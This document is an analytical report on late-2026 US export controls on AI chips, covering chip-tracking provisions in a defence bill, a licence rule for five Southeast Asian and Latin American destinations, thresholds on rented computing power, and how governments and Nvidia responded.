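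The June text responds to the security and sovereignty objections. It would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or physical changes to the hardware. But it would not ban such features, because Commerce would keep its other powers. Commerce would have to explain how the rules apply in countries that restrict sending data abroad, and could recommend looser export controls for chips with the new protections.

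Commerce would have to publish proposed regulations within 270 days and a final rule within a year. The duty would apply when a chip is exported, reexported or transferred within a country. It would not cover a server already running in Johor until someone sold or moved the server.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that "periodic" audits would give dishonest owners time to prepare, and that the register of chip locations and users should be compulsory rather than optional. The second argument is stronger, because Commerce could make audits unpredictable under the existing wording, with the host government's consent, but neither random audits nor location checks work well without a list of the chips that should be there.

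The House passed its first version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Negotiators then worked on a text for both chambers. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the only lawmaker who still had to approve adding three chip bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

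A senior House Republican released the bill's full text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, though the wording may differ from the June version. The other two measures are the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips.

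On 9 December the bill was not yet law, though the House could vote on it that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably pass in some form. If it became law in December 2026 with the June deadlines, companies might not have to comply until December 2027.

### What each method would catch

The table compares the methods for a server sold to an operator in Johor. It assumes that the location software is compulsory and that somebody reads the reports.

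| What happens to the chips | Inspection | Serial-number reporting | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| They go to China before installation | Finds an empty rack, if inspectors visit | Finds nothing if the owner lies | Finds chips that never reply, if somebody expects them to |
| They go to China two months after delivery | Finds the gap only if the visit comes later | Finds nothing if the owner lies | Finds chips that stop replying or reply too slowly |
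| Replicas take their place | Finds them if inspectors test the machines | Finds nothing, because the numbers match | Finds them, because replicas have no key |
| The operator sells them to a neighbour | May find the new owner | Finds the sale if both companies report it | Finds nothing, because the chips hardly move |
| The operator rents them to a company in Shenzhen | May find the customer in the operator's records | Finds nothing | Finds nothing, because the chips stay put |

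Serial-number reporting looks weak on its own, but with it inspectors would know what to count and BIS could notice when reports on a chip stop. A false report could also support a fraud charge. The November 2026 licence rule already requires some reports on sales to US-headquartered buyers.

Location checks have the greatest advantage over site visits when the buyer is large. Software could check every GPU in a large data centre daily, while an officer could examine only a small sample on a visit. It probably makes sense to time every chip's replies and reserve visits for sites where chips don't reply or reply too slowly. Avellar and Grunewald recommend much the same combination.

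None of these methods does much to detect forbidden customers who rent chips. To catch them, an auditor would have to examine how much computing power the operator provides to each client and who owns those clients. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as only moderately effective, and the operator would have to open its customer records to outsiders.

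## The five-country licence rule of November 2026

BIS announced the rule on 16 November 2026 and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. It creates two licence requirements. One covers AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The other covers chips for data centres in any foreign country that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, Russia or Iran.

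The Commerce Department did not invite comments on the rule beforehand. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the department relied on its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies and governments can comment until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule's text, which is unusual. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

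The background was a dispute inside the administration. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. BIS lawyers apparently did not draft the rule's wording, but BIS now has to answer companies' questions about it.

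### A licence for five destinations

The destination licence covers AI chips, servers, and related software and technology. It applies to exports from the United States, reexports from places such as Taiwan, and transfers within each of the five countries. A Johor operator therefore needs a US licence to sell ten servers to a Malaysian company next door. BIS will have trouble enforcing the requirement for domestic transfers, because such a sale leaves no customs record.

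Small buyers seem to need a licence too. Morrison Foerster lists the exception for companies that develop, produce or store the chips among the surviving parts of the Diffusion Rule, but not the exception for small orders. A university in Kuala Lumpur that wants a single server therefore probably has to wait for a licence from BIS. Server factories in Johor that meet the conditions of the manufacturing exception can probably keep receiving chips for assembly without a licence for each shipment.

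It is less clear how hard the licences will be to get. BIS promises case-by-case review for the data centre licence, but its overview of the rule contains no standard for the five destinations. The nearest precedent is the 2023 rule, under which BIS presumed approval for ordinary buyers in many of the countries covered. If officials take the same approach now, most honest buyers will get their chips, and the main burden will be delay. A presumption of denial, or a long queue, would shut many Malaysian operators out of the market.

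BIS gives the same reason for including all five countries, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but the public evidence varies widely between them. The evidence for Malaysia includes the trade gap with China and two large airport seizures. For Singapore there is the Aperia prosecution, and for Thailand there is the Super Micro case, which involves a firm in Bangkok. Indonesia plays a smaller part in the known cases, and Brazil has hardly come up. BIS may have unpublished intelligence. It may also have wanted to cover places where smugglers were likely to go next, which would be sensible but is a different reason from the one it gave.

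The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Commerce could therefore apparently add a country without consulting the State Department, which would have to deal with the diplomatic consequences. The power partly addresses the main objection to a list of countries, that a broker can register a new company in an unlisted country within days, but officials still have to notice the move first. India, for example, is not on the list, although C4ADS traced smuggled chips through it.

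Goods in transit when the rule took effect can still be delivered under the old rules for 30 days, until around 19 December 2026, if they meet certain conditions. Clauses of this kind usually require that a carrier already had the goods and that a customer had ordered them. A server that left Taipei for Johor on 18 November could then qualify, while one still in the factory would need a licence.

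Johnson reports a longer period of 90 days for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales to obtain the new licences. But the 90-day period in the rule applies to data centres that were already supplying computing power to Chinese companies and similar customers. A distributor who relied on the longer period for an ordinary sale to Malaysia could accidentally break the law.

### The exclusion for American companies

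A buyer headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent company is there, does not need the destination licence as long as the required reports go to BIS. Stan says the American companies file these reports monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file them. Under that reading, a Taiwanese manufacturer that ships servers to an American cloud company's site in Johor reports the shipment.

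These reports could give BIS a running record of AI chips arriving at American-owned sites in all five countries, something it has never had for Malaysia. They will be more useful for later checks if they include serial numbers and street addresses rather than only monthly totals.

The November rule excludes only American companies from the licence requirement. The Diffusion Rule gave buyers from 18 partner countries better treatment, and the July 2025 draft would have given temporary relief to companies from "a few dozen friendly nations". Under the November rule, a Japanese telecoms company that wants to put AI chips in a data centre in Johor needs the same licence as a local start-up, even though Japan has its own export controls and cooperates closely with Washington.

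Treating American companies differently is reasonable on security grounds. US officials can question their executives, search their offices under a warrant and seize their assets, none of which they can do to a company in Johor without Malaysia's help. But the exclusion also gives American companies a commercial advantage. An American cloud provider can promise a customer that new servers will be running in March, while a Malaysian rival can do so only if its licence arrives in time. Malaysian firms that own buildings and rent space to American tenants may benefit from the exclusion, since a tenant that owns its servers can still bring them in.

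The exclusion may also tempt smugglers to set up a company with an American headquarters. A rented office in California would cost more than a Malaysian shell company but little compared with the value of the chips. BIS would have to decide whether the office was really a headquarters. The seller's reports would help, because a new company that received hundreds of servers in Malaysia would stand out.

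The exclusion does not carry over to a non-American buyer when the chips are resold. If an American cloud company replaces its H100s in a few years and sells the old ones to a Malaysian operator, that in-country transfer needs a licence. This could matter a good deal over time, because large cloud companies regularly replace their hardware and smaller operators are natural buyers of used servers.

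### How BIS reached rented computing power

Before the new rule, BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 kept rented computing power outside the EAR. BIS has long treated sending hardware or software abroad, or making software available for download there, as an export, but it has not treated a foreign customer's use of a remote machine as one.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS took a similar view of hosted software in several other opinions. If a company ran a program on a US server and a foreign customer used it over a network, no export occurred, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

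The reasoning is that the customer sends in a job and gets back a result, while the controlled item stays where it was. This reasoning works less well for AI chips, because the result may be what the controls are meant to prevent. A company in Shenzhen that trains a model on servers in Johor gets the same finished model as it would if the servers were in Shenzhen. It lacks only the hardware, so it cannot be sure of being able to train the next model.

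The new rule keeps the 2009 opinion in principle and applies the licence requirement to the hardware. A seller needs a licence if it knows, at the time of the sale, that the data centre will supply companies from Macau or a D:5 country above the threshold. If a data centre starts doing so later, the new use counts as a transfer, and whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs the licence.

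The new requirement doesn't apply to rentals below the threshold. It also appears not to cover data centres in the United States, since a chip that stays in Virginia undergoes no export, reexport or foreign transfer. A Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Johor might therefore try to rent them in Virginia, where American officials could at least watch the operator more closely.

Congress has been working on a more direct solution. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill that would extend BIS's authority to foreign persons' remote access to controlled items, for example over the internet. The law firm writes that a widely perceived gap in BIS's powers over cloud computing helped the bill pass the House. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that the bill still needed Senate approval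 and the president's signature.

A company challenging the November rule could cite this bill as evidence that BIS lacked authority over remote access, since the House voted to grant it. BIS could reply that it is controlling how people use exported goods, as it has done for years. Its 2022 chip rule, for instance, restricted goods bound for supercomputers in China. This reply is strong when a seller knows about the Chinese customer before shipping the chips, but weaker when an operator signs up a new customer two years after delivery. In that case, no goods are being shipped or sold, and the only new event is a service that BIS has twice declared to be outside its regulations.

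### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The data centre rule applies when the computing power supplied exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

An operator can rent out 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold, and the 758th takes it over. The result is the same for the H200. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,500 × 8, or 36,000, and

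12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

The 334th B200 therefore exceeds the threshold. With eight chips per server, the limit is about 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers. BIS set a fixed threshold, so each new generation of chips will reduce the number an operator can rent out without a licence.

This is a small amount of hardware by industry standards. At about $31,000 a chip, 758 H100s cost $23.5 million. The servers would draw roughly one megawatt, while BIS's May 2025 guidance applied extra scrutiny only to data centres able to run more than ten megawatts of AI servers. Any operator that has built a large site in Johor for Chinese customers will be far above the threshold.

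TPP measures how fast chips can work, and the threshold seems to set no limit on how long a customer can use them. In principle, 750 H100s running for a year do as much work as 9,000 running for a month, yet the smaller group stays under the threshold while the larger is about twelve times the threshold. Few companies would want to wait a year for a model that competitors could train in a month, so the threshold should still hold back anyone trying to keep up with the leading laboratories. It would do less to stop a patient customer, such as a military research institute with one specialised model to train.

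The rule also leaves unclear whether chips rented to separate customers count together. Suppose an operator in Johor rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies. If BIS adds the customers together, the total is 1,000 chips and the operator needs a licence. If it counts them separately, each is well below the threshold. BIS refers in one sentence to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in others to "companies", which leaves some room for argument. An operator would be wise to assume that everything counts together until BIS clarifies. Morrison Foerster includes the threshold and the counting method among the main issues the industry should consider commenting on.

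### Linked sites, hidden customers and recommender systems

BIS counts "linked data centers" together to stop operators from avoiding the licence requirement by splitting one large contract between two buildings. Linked data centers are sites connected by a network so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta, each site supplies about 7.9 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the licence requirement applies.

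Large cloud companies often connect their sites in this way, so modest sales to Chinese customers in several countries could together exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. This would make that computing power easier to count, but would lose some of the efficiency that makes large cloud networks cheap.

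The outcome is less certain when the customer does the splitting. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and have 7,000 in all. No operator would exceed the threshold alone, and each might be unaware of the others. If the customer itself connected the sites to train one model, BIS could argue that they had become linked, and each operator would reply that it had not known. The customer would also find training slower and more difficult across distant sites than in one building.

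The rule also covers indirect access. If a Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean broker that resells the time to a company in Hangzhou, the operator must find out who uses the machines and cannot just cite the Singaporean name on the contract. According to ABC News, the rule requires data centres that serve companies in China and the other listed countries to identify their end users.

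BIS expects data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This covers more information than the licence test uses. For example, if an individual in Shanghai owns a company headquartered in Singapore that has no parent company, the rule, read literally, does not apply. A seller who discovers the owner should still ask where the company makes its decisions and who will use the computing power. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), written about the older headquarters test, also advises exporters to trace who ultimately owns a buyer.

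BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each user. It says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models, which it fears could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The exemption spares much ordinary business, because Chinese shopping and video companies have customers across Southeast Asia and good reasons to run recommender systems near them.

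The exemption is hard to enforce because the same chips can do both kinds of work. Suppose a Chinese video company rents 1,000 H100s in Johor and uses 600 to recommend videos and 400 to train language models. If BIS leaves the exempt work out of the count, as its wording suggests, only 400 chips count and the operator needs no licence. The next month, the company could switch the other 600 to training without telling anybody. The operator can see how many machines are busy and how much power they draw, but usually not what they are computing, and inspecting customers' jobs would drive away those with trade secrets to protect. Many operators will probably ask for a written promise instead, which depends on the customer's honesty.

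According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also does not let sellers rely on the usual allowance for foreign-made goods in which US parts are a small share of the value if they know of the forbidden use at any point in the supply chain. A covered US-origin chip stays under the data centre rule even after somebody builds it into a much larger foreign machine.

### Data centres already serving Chinese companies

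Some operators were already supplying Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. BIS warns that those that do not will "face future export restrictions".

The deadline is tight because an operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. If it applied on 1 December, BIS would have 78 days to decide. Officials would need to learn who the customers were, who owned them and what they did with the chips, and other agencies might want to be consulted. Neither the applicant nor its customers can control how long this takes. An operator could avoid the problem by cutting its Chinese business below the threshold, if its contracts allowed this at such short notice.

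The threat of "future export restrictions" is also oddly worded, because the usual consequence of breaking an export rule is a fine or a prosecution. The wording suggests that BIS would mainly cut off the operator's supply of new chips and parts, perhaps through the Entity List. That would seriously hurt a company that planned to expand, but an operator that already had all the chips it wanted might accept the risk and carry on for a few years, particularly if it had no business in the United States.

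Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. An operator that signed such a customer in 2025 could cite two BIS opinions in its defence. It bought the chips lawfully and provided a service that BIS had said was not subject to its regulations, so treating the arrangement as a breach now would penalise the operator for relying on the agency's own statements.

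BIS has a stronger case for requiring licences in future than for casting doubt on past deployments. Some companies may have ignored its May 2025 warning about training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But the warning did not cover ordinary commercial customers, as many of the Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia presumably were.

### Three buyers in Johor

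Suppose three companies in Johor each order 100 servers from Taiwan in December 2026, and each server contains eight H100s. Each order has a total TPP of 800 × 15,832, or about 12.7 million, so a company that rented its whole order to Chinese customers would just exceed the threshold.

| Buyer | Licence because of the destination | Licence because of the customers |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Not needed if the seller files its reports | Needed only if it supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP |
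| Malaysian operator with local customers | Needed | Not needed |
| Malaysian operator renting all the servers to a Chinese company | Needed | Needed, unless the customer runs only recommender systems |

The manufacturer confirms that the American cloud company's ultimate parent is in the United States, ships the servers and includes them in its next report. But if the cloud company's Johor site is linked to others in Singapore and Tokyo, its Chinese customers at all three may count together, so it could exceed the threshold even if none of them is large. The manufacturer would then need a licence for the new servers if it knew that had happened, and the cloud company would need one for a new service that took it over the threshold.

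The Malaysian operator with local customers faces the greatest change, although it has done nothing that worries US officials. Before 19 November it could simply have placed the order. Now the manufacturer has to apply for a licence, and the operator has to supply information about its owners, building and customers. Suppose one customer is the local subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker and uses 50 of the chips. The subsidiary counts as Chinese because of its parent, but the operator needs no second kind of permission because 50 H100s are far below the threshold. The operator still needs to know about the parent, in case the carmaker later asks for 800.

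The operator with the large Chinese customer needs approval on both grounds. BIS will review the data centre side case by case, so a refusal is not certain. If the same operator already rented 100 older servers to the customer, it would also need a licence by 17 February to continue that service. It could move six of those servers to other uses, which would leave 94 servers, or 752 chips, just under the threshold. But it would then have no room under the threshold to rent the customer any of the new servers.

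A fourth company might be a subsidiary of the Chinese customer that wants to buy the servers and run its own data centre. It has needed a licence since 2023, and in January 2026 BIS kept a presumption of denial for such buyers. Unless BIS has since changed that policy, a Chinese company still has a better chance of renting 800 H100s in Johor than of buying them there, though the gap has narrowed because renting at this scale now needs permission too. There is some justification for the difference, because the operator can cut off the customer's access if BIS withdraws a licence for a service, while a server the customer owns is much harder to take back.

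The rule would also have required a licence for the 2,400 H100s that a company in eastern China reportedly bought through a Malaysian shell company. The shell company would have had to convince US officials as well as a salesman. The officials could have compared its application with others and asked why a company with no history wanted $120 million worth of servers. They might still have believed a well-prepared front company with a real data centre. The licence also would not physically prevent the chips from leaving Johor after delivery.

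### Chip designers and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Instead of smuggling finished chips, a Chinese company could also get around the controls by setting up a firm in Singapore to design an AI chip and order it from a foundry in Taiwan. BIS's January 2025 foundry rule addresses this by presuming that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips for data centres unless the foundry or packaging firm overcomes that presumption.

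Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), a notice from April, lists three ways to do so: relying on a BIS-approved chip designer, a BIS-approved packaging company, or a designer that meets the criteria for "authorized" status. The November rule reduces these options for designers in destinations that need a licence for AI chips, which now include the five countries. Morrison Foerster adds that the location of the designer's ultimate parent can matter. An honest design firm in Penang or Singapore may therefore find it harder to get an advanced chip made, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI.

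BIS also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It restored the older licence requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. For a seller, this mainly tidies up the regulations.

### Threats against countries that tolerate evasion

Licences bind companies, but BIS also wants foreign governments to help prevent evasion. In the rule, Commerce says it will monitor "for countries that tolerate evasion" and consider consequences such as import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and people involved could be added to the Entity List or temporarily barred from receiving exports.

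The measures against a country could affect industries well beyond AI. Import restrictions might hurt Malaysian furniture makers or Thai food companies that have never handled a chip. A country given a lower status in the export control system could also lose licence exceptions for other goods, so a Malaysian factory might wait longer for American machine tools or software. The rule presumably includes these measures because they are serious threats to economies that depend on trade.

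Further licence requirements for chips would be easier for Washington to impose because the destination rule excludes American buyers. Officials can make licensing stricter for Malaysia without stopping American cloud companies from building there. Malaysian, Japanese and European operators would bear most of the burden. To extend the requirements to a country outside the five, such as India, Washington would probably start by adding it to the list.

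BIS doesn't explain in its overview what it means to "tolerate" evasion, which matters to a government that is trying to cooperate. Malaysia requires permits for exports of AI chips and has seized two large shipments, so it could hardly be accused of ignoring smuggling altogether, though US officials might reasonably ask why it took so long to collect importers' names. Renting is more awkward for Malaysia because the chips never leave the country. An operator in Johor that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company without applying for a US licence may therefore break no Malaysian law. To stop it, the government would have to pass a new law or pressure the operator informally, in both cases to enforce a foreign rule.

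## How the five countries and the industry responded, November and December 2026

In the first two weeks, the five governments told companies to follow the new rule or said they were still studying it, and several asked Washington for details. None openly defied it. China threatened countermeasures. The largest practical effect came from Nvidia, which in late November reportedly stopped shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list.

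### Malaysia and Singapore

On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should comply with the rule, which he thought would give investors "clear direction", according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was still asking the US embassy and trade officials about licensing and about data centres that provide services to third parties. He planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements.

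The rule took effect the next day, whether or not Malaysia had received that message. This gap in communication probably did little harm to new purchases, because the seller normally applies for the licence. It matters more for operators that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, since they need their own licences by 17 February 2027. Some early press coverage may have misled these operators. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the whole rule would start 90 days after publication, but the 90 days apply only to existing rentals of this kind.

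Johari also said that he needed names and shipping manifests before acting against anyone over re-exports. A day later his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review past chip shipments under its own law, according to Alhadjri and Zain. Malaysia has required permits for AI chips only since July 2025, so a company that sent servers to China in 2024 with accurate customs papers may have broken US law but not Malaysian law. The review could therefore clear a company that US investigators still had good reason to pursue.

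Two Singaporean ministries responded within hours, announcing that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). On 17 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help US authorities check how companies in Singapore use their chips, but repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Singapore had already helped with the US check at Megaspeed in June 2025.

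Wong also explained why he thought Singapore could manage the effect on its trade. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) gives 2025 figures showing that Nvidia attributed to Singapore 22 per cent of its revenue from chip sales, although only 1 per cent of the chips were used there. Whether a sale needs the new licence depends on where the chips go. A Singapore company buying servers for a site in Texas is not subject to the five-country requirement, but it would need a licence to buy them for Johor, which is in Malaysia. Wong was more concerned about the small share of chips that companies use in Singapore.

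For those users, Singapore wants what its ministers call "trusted access". The digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, on the day of Wong's offer, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements. Neither has publicly described these in detail. A fast licensing route for companies that accept inspections would suit both sides, but it would resemble the "validated end user" status that BIS has just removed along with most of the Diffusion Rule.

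### Thailand and Indonesia

Thai officials mostly tried to reassure people. The commerce minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, said chips from the United States made up 0.7 per cent of Thailand's chip imports, so the impact might be small. Bangkokbiznews (2026), which quotes her, also gives a preliminary figure of 6 to 7 per cent, based on tariff codes, without explaining the difference.

Neither figure is a good guide to Thailand's exposure. An H100 server shipped from Taiwan needs a US licence just as one from California does, but Thai statistics would normally count it as an import from Taiwan. They may not count it as a chip, because servers usually come under a tariff code for computers. Thai factories also import large quantities of ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which makes AI chips look like a small part of the trade.

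Suphajee acknowledged that import figures could not settle the question, since the rule also affects renting chips and serving customers in other countries. Her ministry's spokesman stressed that the rule was not a ban. He was concerned about access to chips, data centre investment and the burden on companies, and thought non-US investors were more exposed.

Thailand's finance ministry expected chips to take somewhat longer to obtain under the rule, but thought the US conditions would help Thailand put its data centre industry in order, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). The central bank predicted a limited impact if Thai businesses could meet the US requirements and explain their investments (Reuters, *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs*, 2026). Many operators could probably do both, but one whose main customer is a Chinese AI company might not.

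Indonesia began by reviewing the possible effects, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). On 27 November its communications and digital minister, Meutya Hafid, set out a plan to agree a single position among ministries, keep enforcing rules against misuse of data centres, and ask US officials how to get licences. She urged operators to know who their customers are and what they use the machines for, which she called "Know Your Customer's Workload". Knowing what the machines are used for is much harder, because operators usually cannot see what a customer is computing.

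Hafid also said that most AI services used by the public, including recommender systems, fall outside the rule, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). This is only partly right. BIS exempts recommender systems when it counts the computing power that a data centre supplies to Chinese companies, but the five-country licence covers the hardware. An Indonesian online shop that buys AI servers to recommend products would apparently still need a licence.

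### Brazil, China and ASEAN

Brazil's government was still assessing the impact a day after the announcement, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, writes that the rule could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centres encouraged by a tax incentive scheme called Redata. He notes that the rule requires licences and is not a general embargo. Even so, the Brazilian state may now need a US licence for the supercomputer, which has no connection with China.

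China objected to the rule as a whole. Hours before President Trump was due in Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, its foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the curbs on remote access (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), but does not seem to have specified them.

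Webindia123's *China threatens countermeasures against US restrictions on advanced semiconductor access* (2026) reports China's complaint that the controls disrupt semiconductor supply chains. The complaint has some merit, given the halt in shipments that followed. But Beijing also had a direct interest, because Chinese companies were about to lose easy access to rented Nvidia chips.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which four of the five countries belong, finished a summit in Manila around the time of the announcement. It does not appear to have taken a joint position, perhaps because its members' interests differ. Vietnam has been subject to chip licence requirements since 2023. The Philippines is not on the new list and could attract projects that leave Malaysia. Singapore and Indonesia are each talking to Washington separately.

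Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article published before the rule, describes two dilemmas for the region: whether to align with American or Chinese technology, and how to prevent illegal diversion. ASEAN could make progress on diversion without settling which technology to align with. For example, Malaysian and Thai customs could exchange serial numbers even if their governments disagreed about China.

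### Data centre investment and Chinese tenants

Malaysia probably has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. That averages about $850 million for each of the 117 approved projects, though the investment total and the project count may not cover exactly the same projects.

Thailand had 42 data centres in February 2026, with 3,400 megawatts of computing load and investment of about 750 billion baht ($22.2 billion), according to Reuters. Much of that capacity must still be planned or under construction, since other estimates put working capacity at a few hundred megawatts. Reuters has since put TikTok's investment in Thailand this year at $24.61 billion, more than the February total for the whole country.

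Because TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, the outcome depends on who owns the chips and what they are used for. If TikTok bought AI servers itself, the older headquarters test would apply, and BIS would probably refuse the licence. If it rented them from a Thai operator to recommend videos, that use would be exempt from the data centre rule, although the operator would still need a licence to import the servers. If it used the rented servers to train a language model, the operator would also need permission for that once it passed the threshold.

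Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that Thailand has limited direct exposure to the chip restrictions but that the limits on serving Chinese companies could affect its expansion.

About 32 to 63 per cent of the region's data centre capacity is linked to China, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026). A link could mean a Chinese owner, tenant or lender, and the rule treats each differently. Some of the capacity is also ordinary servers that the rule does not cover, so even the lower figure may overstate how much business needs a new US licence.

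However, the threshold of roughly one megawatt of servers does little to help operators whose Chinese tenants do use AI chips. An operator that rented just a tenth of a 100-megawatt AI site to Chinese companies for training models would exceed it about tenfold.

### Nvidia's halt in shipments

On 26 November the technology site Engadget relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had suspended shipments of AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Antara News reported that Dell, Super Micro and other manufacturers had told clients that Nvidia was not allowing their orders to go to those countries. Indonesia's government said it had received no official notice from the companies. Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) dates Nvidia's order to 29 November, which seems inconsistent with a report three days earlier. It was unclear whether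 the halt was temporary.

The rule made some interruption inevitable. After 19 November, a manufacturer needed a licence to ship AI servers to an ordinary Malaysian buyer unless the goods were already in transit, and BIS is unlikely to have issued many licences in a week. But the reported halt leaves out Brazil, where the same licence requirement applies. It is also unclear whether Nvidia stopped orders from American cloud companies, which do not need the licence. If it did, it went further than the law required.

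Nvidia had reason to be cautious because Megaspeed, once one of its large customers, had just gone on the Entity List. Avoiding another such case might be worth a few weeks of lost sales. For a buyer in Bangkok or Jakarta, though, Nvidia's caution has the same effect as a refusal by BIS, and there is no formal process for asking Nvidia to reconsider.

The table separates what had happened by early December from what people expected to happen.

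| Effect | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia servers stop going to four countries | Reported as happening, length unknown | Notices from manufacturers to clients |
| Financing for Malaysian data centres stalls | Began before the rule | Bankers' estimate of 13 November |
| Malaysia reviews past chip shipments | Announced, no results yet | Deputy trade minister |
| Thai data centre projects face delays and higher costs | Forecast | An unnamed industry source |
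| Customers move to American cloud companies | Forecast | Unnamed analysts |
| Thailand's economy suffers little | Forecast, if companies meet US terms | Bank of Thailand |

The bankers estimated the stalled financing three days before BIS announced the rule, when the Megaspeed allegations were already in the news, so their estimate does not show how lenders reacted to the announcement. The rule may have made lenders more nervous, or it may have calmed some of them by replacing rumours with terms they could read. Johari said he was unclear how the rule would affect individual firms' financing.

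### The advantage to American cloud companies

Garekar describes the likely result in Singapore as a "two-tier operating environment", in which local and other non-American operators need licences while Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google are exempt. The phrase recalls the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration criticised for "downgrading" partner countries. The new rule instead ranks companies within a country, so an American company in Singapore is now in a better position than a Singaporean one.

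The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) cites an industry source in Thailand who expects that Thai operators, too, will need staff who understand international regulations and new systems for checking customers. They would have to find out who owns each customer and whether it passes its computing power on to someone else. Some analysts think companies that want reliable access to the newest chips may move to the American platforms.

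A rough calculation shows why delay could matter more than paperwork. The Thai investment figures imply a cost of about $6.5 million per megawatt ($22.2 billion divided by 3,400). A 20-megawatt site would then cost about $130 million. If a Thai operator had borrowed the whole sum at 8 per cent, an invented but plausible rate, each month of waiting for servers would cost

$130 million × 0.08 ÷ 12 ≈ $870,000

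in interest, before any lost rent. That would pay for three AI servers. An American rival next door could avoid this cost, provided that Nvidia was still shipping to it. Large cloud companies can also spread the work of complying over dozens of sites, while a local firm may have to hire a specialist for a single building.

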